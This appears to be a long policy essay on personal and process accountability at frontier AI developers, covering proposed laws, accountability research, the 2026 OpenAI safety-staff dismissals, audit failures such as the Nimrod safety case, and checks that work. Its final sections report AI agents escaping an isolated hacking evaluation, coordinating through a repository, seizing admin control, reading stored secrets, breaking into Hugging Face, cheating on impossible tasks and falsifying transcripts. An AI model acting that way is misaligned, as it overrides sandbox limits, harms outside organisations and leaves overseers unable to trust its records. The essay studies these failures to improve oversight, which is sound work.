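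Later bills mostly moved away from named people. New York's original RAISE Act required developers to designate senior compliance personnel. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment in March replaced this with a duty to describe the company's internal governance. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would similarly require a developer's safety framework to cover "internal governance practices", but not to name an officer.

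Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would reverse this trend. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI's blueprint for a federal law, would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. A standing government team, modelled on the one that supervises the largest American banks, would examine the developer's safety practices. This would provide the regular questioning that seems to account for much of the British regime's effect. Unlike the British regime, however, the blueprint describes penalties only for developers, not for the officer.

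*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a named person to every consequential decision, including early ones such as which incidents to class as minor. Before anyone acts, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether it could still be undone. The public would see a summary. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, so that it could not keep running after people had forgotten its purpose. A company could start doing this without a law, but the named person would then face only the consequences the company chose.

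It is also unclear whether executives need a separate duty for AI. British regulators asked banks this about the AI they use, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* reports that respondents opposed a separate duty. A bank's executives already answer for the lending or trading in which it uses AI. At an AI developer, the model is the main product and the main source of danger, so the case for a separate duty is stronger.

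### Calls to prosecute executives

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to harsher proposals. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on AI hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

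Other proposals differ in what they would punish:

- Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wants prosecutors to charge chief executives when their products break the law. He has also proposed 20-year sentences for developers who press on towards superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.
- The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, compares testing AI without proper safeguards to driving drunk, which is a crime because of the risk it creates.
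- Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, would hold executives personally liable when they knowingly endanger the public.

Only some forms of executive liability would make an executive answer for the safety process. Prosecuting a chief executive whenever a product breaks the law would punish careful and careless leaders alike. If liability required knowledge, an executive could avoid it by not asking questions. The "had reason to know" standard in the Hawley-Murphy bill handles this problem better because it covers what a competent leader would have found out.

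American law has precedents for punishing executives for failures they did not know about. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. Under these rulings, officers could be convicted without having taken part in a violation or known about it, unless they showed that they were powerless to prevent it.

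Slabe nevertheless proposes an offence for companies, not individuals. A developer whose AI system caused serious harm would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. The offence would also cover models used only inside the company. But a convicted company would still have to work out which of its leaders should have acted. A statement of responsibilities would set this out in advance, so the two approaches could work together.

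### A name without power

A company could satisfy any of these rules by appointing a figurehead, such as a safety chief who cannot delay a launch. A milder form of this problem already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for assigning owners to its risks, because it was unclear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer owned all of them.

One reply is that personal penalties make figureheads harder to recruit. Before accepting the job, a capable person who could lose a career over a bad release has a strong reason to demand a budget, a team and the right to stop work. Someone ambitious or well paid enough might accept without them, so an outsider should also check that the executive has them. SB 1047 would have had the yearly auditor assess whether the designated people were really empowered. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether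 anyone had used or tested the power to stop work, since a power that nobody has tried may not work in practice.

Approval by a regulator would also help, but it isn't a guarantee. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post. Firms did withdraw 98 applications in the year to September, though, and perhaps withdrew some of them to avoid a refusal.

The best protection is to name the person with the final say on a release, who at most AI developers is the chief executive. If only the head of safety is personally accountable, the person with the most power over the decision faces the least risk. The British regime and Sarbanes-Oxley both cover the chief executive as well as the relevant specialist.

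### Blame for someone else's decision

The named person could also become a scapegoat. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, was an early test of Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. A judge in a civil case later held him liable for about $2.9 billion. Although top executives had signed off on the company's financial reports, prosecutors still had to prove who knew about the fraud.

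Supporters of named accountability can reduce this risk by holding whoever makes the final decision responsible for it. If a superior overrules the named executive, the superior should do so in writing and answer for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record the name of anyone who overrides a warning and have reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable when it was made, not whether it turned out well. The *Park* defence protects an executive who could not have prevented the harm, and the duty-holder system lets an officer hand a risk to someone with more power.

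A chief executive can also apply pressure without giving an order, by saying "I'm sure you'll find a way to make the date" and leaving nothing on paper. The named executive therefore needs the right to disregard anything short of a signed order, and a direct route to the board if the pressure continues. Even then, an executive whose job and shares depend on the chief executive may give in. That executive would deserve some of the blame, because they were named for their power to refuse.

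### The invented release case under this model

Suppose the law makes the chief technology officer answer for the developer's release process. The officer must then make sure that someone competent and independent decides whether the three failed tests are faulty, but does not have to decide this personally.

The officer would first find out which dangers the three tests cover, then have people from outside both teams rerun them. The officer would also have to question a pass mark that ignores which tests failed, even if the model met it. If this work took longer than nine days, the officer would postpone the release or remove the dangerous feature from the first version.

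The chief executive could still order the release on time, but only in a signed statement to the board explaining why the safety lead's objection is wrong, and would then answer for that decision.

If the model later caused harm, a regulator would ask what the officer knew, what a competent person in that job would have asked and what the officer did about the answers. An officer who had commissioned the rerun and acted on a result that was honestly reported but wrong would have a good defence. One who had taken the product lead's word would be in much the same position as TSB's information chief and could face a fine or a ban. The company would pay for the damage in either case.

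## Does personal accountability make people careful or silent?

The officer in the last version of the release case could lose their career over a careless decision. Supporters of professional and named-executive accountability expect that risk to make people think harder, while those who favor process-based accountability expect it to make people hide bad news, because nobody can punish an engineer for a problem that stays hidden.

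Both predictions can be true, since accountability could make people think more carefully about a decision and also make them less likely to tell anyone what went wrong. Psychologists have tested the effect on decisions in experiments. The best evidence on silence comes from hospitals and air traffic control.

### How accountability changes judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability. Researchers typically told some participants that they would have to justify their judgements to somebody, told others that their answers were anonymous, and compared the two groups. Accountability often made people work harder, but only some kinds made them more self-critical, and the extra effort sometimes made their judgements worse. For example, people who expected to explain themselves sometimes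 gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use all the information they were given.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about a particular result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments to defend what they did.

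A safety lead at an AI developer often works under nearly the opposite conditions, because everyone knows the chief executive wants the model released on time. A tribunal of outside peers would be a better audience, provided the lead knows from the start of testing that the tribunal may ask for reasons. If an executive first asks for reasons after the release, the lead will mostly defend the release.

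Psychologists also compare "process accountability" with "outcome accountability". In their experiments, process accountability means judging how an individual reasoned, not auditing an organisation's controls. A medical tribunal that examines a doctor's reasoning is therefore process accountability in the psychologists' sense, but professional accountability in the sense used for AI developers.

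*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, 1996) compared accountability for how people reach a judgment with accountability for how accurate it is. In two experiments, people estimated probabilities. Some expected to explain how they had reached their estimates, others expected to be judged only on accuracy, and a control group expected neither. Expecting to explain their reasoning improved people's calibration, meaning events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Expecting to be judged only on accuracy mainly added noise to their estimates.

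Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) found a similar benefit in *Deescalation Strategies*, where students divided a company's marketing money between products and then learned that their choice was doing badly. Students who expected the researchers to judge how they made their decisions put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. An AI developer that has spent months on a troubled training run faces the same temptation to continue it.

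*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017) reports the largest experiment, in which Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to four groups for a ten-month tournament. One group answered for its reasoning, meaning how well it followed good forecasting practice, another for its accuracy, a third for both, and a control group for neither. All three accountable groups beat the control group. The accuracy group also did better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time. But the reasoning group's explanations were more useful to other people, whose own forecasts improved after reading them. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

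So the early warnings against outcome accountability were too broad. Outcome accountability can work when people get frequent results and have time to learn from them, as the forecasters did. Catastrophic failures of AI models are hopefully too rare for that. Suppose a careful safety lead approves releases that each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a careless one approves releases that each have a 5% chance. After ten releases, about 90% of careful leads (0.99¹⁰) and 60% of careless ones (0.95¹⁰) would have a clean record, so a tribunal would have to judge them mostly on their reasoning. A developer could still score its safety staff on smaller predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as whether a safeguard will block a new kind of attack.

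None of the participants in these experiments risked a career, as doctors do, at least in principle. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, by Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020), reviews 37 studies of how the risk of being sued affects care. Among 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence that this risk made a difference and five found limited evidence that it did. Insurance usually pays the damages, so these results are weaker evidence about the threat of losing a licence. Still, medicine has the most data of any profession, and those data offer little support for the idea that more legal exposure leads to better work.

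### Why better teams can report more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, set out to show that well-led hospital teams made fewer mistakes with drugs. She used six months of staff reports and chart reviews from eight units in two hospitals. Her paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highly tended to have more recorded errors. The rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days.

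Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about their errors. She had an observer who did not know the error rates interview the staff and rank the units by openness. This ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in the more open units treated mistakes as something to report and discuss, while nurses in other units expected blame.

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not count errors that nobody detected, so some of the difference between units may have been real. But her study shows why a low number of reports is ambiguous. An AI developer that records two incidents a year may be safer than one that records 40, or its staff may have learned to keep quiet.

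In 2001 Denmark changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international group of aviation organisations, reports that the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Mistakes can't have risen that much, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers being more willing to report. The increase shows that the service knew more about its problems, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

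The Danish law also made it an offence not to report. Controllers therefore kept a personal duty, but they could be punished for concealing a mistake and no longer for making it. This addresses much of the worry that personal accountability makes people silent. Supporters of personal accountability for engineers at AI developers could propose the same approach, with far more severe penalties for hiding a test result than for an honest misjudgement. It is compatible with the blame-free investigations that supporters of process-based accountability want, and it does not require engineers to be licensed.

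Removing formal penalties will not end silence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, media and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. About 85% remembered at least one time they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A safety researcher who keeps delaying other people's launches could easily get that reputation, even without a tribunal.

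Companies can fall silent for similar reasons. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, developers may fear that regulators will treat each near miss they disclose as evidence of guilt, and so disclose fewer. Regulators can reduce the problem by reserving their harshest penalties for incidents that companies hide.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Nurses and controllers were reporting their own mistakes. It is harder to report a danger that comes from an employer's decisions, and harder still to report it to someone outside the company.

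Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reported that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

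The dispute began with a leak to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

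The researchers gave their side in public posts. Balesni said OpenAI told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had asked the company to remove it.

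All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their joint letter, they say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

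OpenAI has not published what the violations were, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It may have good legal reasons for withholding them, as thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Its interest in secrecy is also reasonable, because a leaked design could help competitors build models that are harder to monitor. Anthropic's agreement with METR also includes an instruction to employees not to share model architectures.

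However, staff had seen something similar before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers with safety backgrounds. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Two disputed cases do not establish a pattern of retaliation. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped it was just "a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

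If the remaining employees don't know which conversation or file led to the dismissals, their safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that staff will not tell auditors what is really happening. These are second-hand reports from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals. OpenAI's later agreements give outside evaluators access, but they still depend on employees who are willing to talk.

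A professional duty to speak would have changed what the two sides had to prove. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. It also requires them to keep an employer's information confidential unless the law or the code allows disclosure. If Korbak and Balesni had worked under such a code with legal backing, OpenAI would have had to identify what they disclosed and argue that the code did not permit it. An independent tribunal could then have decided whether METR was an appropriate authority and whether the disclosure served to prevent harm.

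The researchers might not have won, because a tribunal would probably disapprove of careless handling of trade secrets and of disappearing messages in exchanges that a professional may later have to account for. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice, which is fair for private chats but less so for contact with an investigator. The duty would have helped Wang only if the email was a pretext.

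Part of the remedy does not require a profession. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules and an approved channel that keeps records would protect honest employees from suspicion and make real leaks easier to prove.

### The resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted more coordination between developers and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He argued in an interview with Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills (2026) reported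 in *Scoop* that he had given up his equity to leave.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but he came to believe that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned of the same dangers and called for the industry to slow down. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

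A professional duty to speak would have changed much less here. Coxon spoke anyway, and no one has reported that Anthropic tried to stop him. Such duties usually concern a specific danger, such as a beam that is too weak or a hidden test result. A tribunal could examine whether Anthropic had skipped a particular safeguard, but it could hardly rule on whether the whole industry was moving too fast. If Coxon knew of particular cut corners, the duty might have led him to report them earlier to a body able to investigate them. A right to refuse dangerous work might also have let him object and keep his job.

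Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic employees can disagree openly, though one senior person's freedom is weak evidence about everyone else's. Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Employees are somewhat safer when they speak out together, because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people for signing a letter. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. The dismissed researchers said nearly 400 of them worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. But a letter with that many signatories has to stay general. A warning about a particular test may come from the only two people who ran it, and they have less protection.

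### What protects a person who speaks

California's SB 53 offers the most specific protection. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, or adopting rules or contracts that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency and safety rules. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

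That is a strong rule for anyone it covers, but it has three large gaps:

- *Who speaks.* It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni might well qualify. Coxon, who trained models, probably would not. Other Californian law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.
- *Who listens.* The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators, journalists and the public are not on the list, so SB 53 would protect a concern that Korbak raised with his managers but not the same concern in a message to METR.
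- *What it is about.* A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who notices a sloppy test may not know whether it could lead to anything that bad.

Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. These rules are useful because they stop a manager from quietly suppressing a complaint. However, anonymity offers little protection in a small team, where only a few people may have seen the result being reported. In 2024, employees had no confidential way to share information with an inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct as OpenAI's chief executive, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's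 *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

Non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a company, can also deter people from speaking after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up equity in 2024 to stay free to criticise it. OpenAI's exit documents included a provision that could cancel departing employees' equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision and should have, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*.

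OpenAI told CNBC that it had never taken back vested equity and would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing promises that were not mutual, as Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports. The next month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees asked all AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff take concerns to the public without retaliation, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. SB 53 has since adopted part of what they wanted by protecting reports to officials and managers, but it gives no right to warn the public. Employees can also have a financial reason to stay quiet without any clause, because those who resign in protest usually lose their unvested shares.

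All these protections aim to get people to speak, but executives may still not act on what they hear. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That promise would not have changed the executives' reply, but the signed override that supporters of named-executive accountability propose might have, because it would put the personal risk on the executive who hears the warning. It would also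 give engineers no new reason to keep quiet.

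## Do checks and records find danger or only document it?

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring had noticed the problem themselves. Supporters of process-based accountability want routine tests, audits and records to reveal such problems even when no employee happens to notice them. Sceptics think a company can complete every check, file every record and still miss the most important hazard. The records may even do harm if people see a thick safety report and stop looking for hazards.

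### The argument of *The Audit Society*

Michael Power, an accounting professor, made the best-known case for this suspicion in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that people mostly took the value of this checking on trust.

His argument starts from the limits on an auditor's time and knowledge. An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital and may not be able to tell good surgery from bad. The auditor can much more easily check the hospital's system for controlling quality, for example whether it has a policy and whether staff filled in the forms. The hospital learns what auditors look for and produces more of it. Eventually the auditor can truthfully report that the system is in order, although nobody has looked hard at the surgery. If patients then die, people tend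 to blame that auditor and demand more audits, so failures rarely count against auditing itself.

An auditor at an AI developer would also be tempted to check whatever is easiest to confirm. Confirming that the safety team filed its report before a release might take an afternoon, while finding out whether the model would deceive its developers could take months. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's safety policy excludes the harder work by design, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the models are safe.

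In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae looked for this drift in workplace safety. A safety audit usually ends with corrective actions, a list of things the company must fix. The researchers found that the actions they studied mostly dealt with paperwork and administration and seldom with serious hazards. This fits Power's argument well, but a site that had already dealt with its hazards would also get mostly paperwork findings, so the pattern alone can't prove that the auditors missed anything.

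Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, also concluded that safety audits had become a ritual, and that preparing for them distracted companies from making work safer. But the faults they list look repairable: workers take no part, staff produce paperwork just for the audit, managers chase a good score, the criteria are confusing, and some auditors lack skill or independence. A company could interview workers, drop the score and hire better auditors. Le Coze and Dupré, writing about audits in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, likewise see much room to improve how industry assesses safety.

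So the defenders of auditing blame bad design. Power's reasoning suggests that bad design will recur, because an auditor with two weeks and a fixed fee will choose checks that fit into two weeks. The loss of a British military aircraft is a hard case for the defenders, because a document had been written specifically to find hazards and an independent adviser was there to check it.

### The Nimrod safety case

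On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had touched something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew could not reach.

The danger had built up over decades. In the original design, a hot-air pipe ran close to fuel pipes. In about 1979 the manufacturer added a cooling system that used hot air from the engines, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

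The Nimrod also had a safety case. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

In his 2009 review of the Nimrod disaster, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

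BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case. It left about 40% of its listed hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet in 2004 its staff gave the customer the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave held the company substantially responsible for the safety case's failure.

The ministry's team wrote the third phase, in which it was supposed to deal with the remaining hazards. The team had left the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. It accepted the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft as tolerable because it mistakenly assumed that a fuel leak there was improbable.

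QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes. Its staff supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports and asked no searching questions at the meeting where the customer accepted the work. Haddon-Cave also held QinetiQ partly responsible.

People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. Each organisation could also be reassured by the involvement of the other two. BAE Systems responds in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That may be true of the exact source of the leak, but it doesn't explain why so many hazards were still open.

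Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, but he did not conclude that they were useless. He also named and criticised ten individuals, so he did not let the process excuse the people who ran it.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new regulator for military aviation and the system of duty holders. UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists the four that the government rejected. One would have created a professional body for safety experts, a step towards professional accountability. Another would have renamed safety cases "risk cases", a small change that might have reminded their authors to look for danger.

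The dissent report in OpenAI's training guidelines gives one employee the job that QinetiQ nominally had, and makes it harder to approve a safety case without reading it. But a dissenter who expects the run to go ahead regardless could write a few paragraphs that raise no serious objection.

### Checks that reduced harm

Some checks work. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Before cutting, for example, the team had to confirm aloud the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so some of the improvement may have occurred because staff knew researchers were watching.

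David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found much less benefit when hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists. Across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. But a ticked form doesn't prove that the surgical team stopped to talk, so the same checklist may have worked as a safety check in some operating theatres and been only paperwork in others.

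In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) had intensive care units follow five steps to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. This study also had no control group, but the researchers counted infections rather than completed forms.

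The best evidence comes from workplace inspections in California, because the state chose some of the workplaces at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries was 26% lower, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors worked for the state, visited the sites and could impose fines. The result counts against a crude reading of Power, which would imply that all checking is empty ritual.

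These successes involved infections and injuries, which are frequent enough to count, so people can find out within a year or two whether a check is working. AI developers mostly lack such frequent outcomes, and they can't wait for enough catastrophes to judge their checks. They have to track lesser events instead, for example by measuring how often their staff catch a staged escape and how quickly they act on real warnings.

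### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several real warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents could download software only through an internal repository, and security tools watched for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what staff noticed and how they responded:

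| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages through the repository, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation in which agents were misusing the repository | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
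| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | – | Evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert pointed to the agents | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to the break-in |

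OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find out until about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The checks had found danger three times before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the evaluations did not understand the findings. In June, responders had worked out that agents were using the repository as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not know this. They fixed the immediate technical flaw and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out.

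The on-call staff had an excuse, because an evaluation of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, which makes an alert from one easy to dismiss. NASA's engineers had similarly grown used to damaged O-rings. Staff will find it hardest to recognise an emergency during the riskiest tests, so those tests need stricter rules for stopping.

The technical report names no individual as the owner of the failed controls. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to such an incident and who can pause or restart the work, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July. The controls also depended on one another too much, so a failure in one exposed the next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

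OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, though it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches future incidents.

The outside investigation could not establish which controls had failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for the evaluator METR. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's response. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the public account of the failed controls comes mainly from OpenAI.

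METR's investigators did find one organisational fault. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Screening out the impossible tasks beforehand would have removed much of the agents' reason to break the rules.

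The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Auditors of AI developers have to consider that a model may alter records it can access, just as financial auditors consider that a dishonest employee may alter the books. OpenAI's write-once storage helps only if the record is accurate when it is first stored.

### What Anthropic's reviews found

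After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems. The earliest happened in April.

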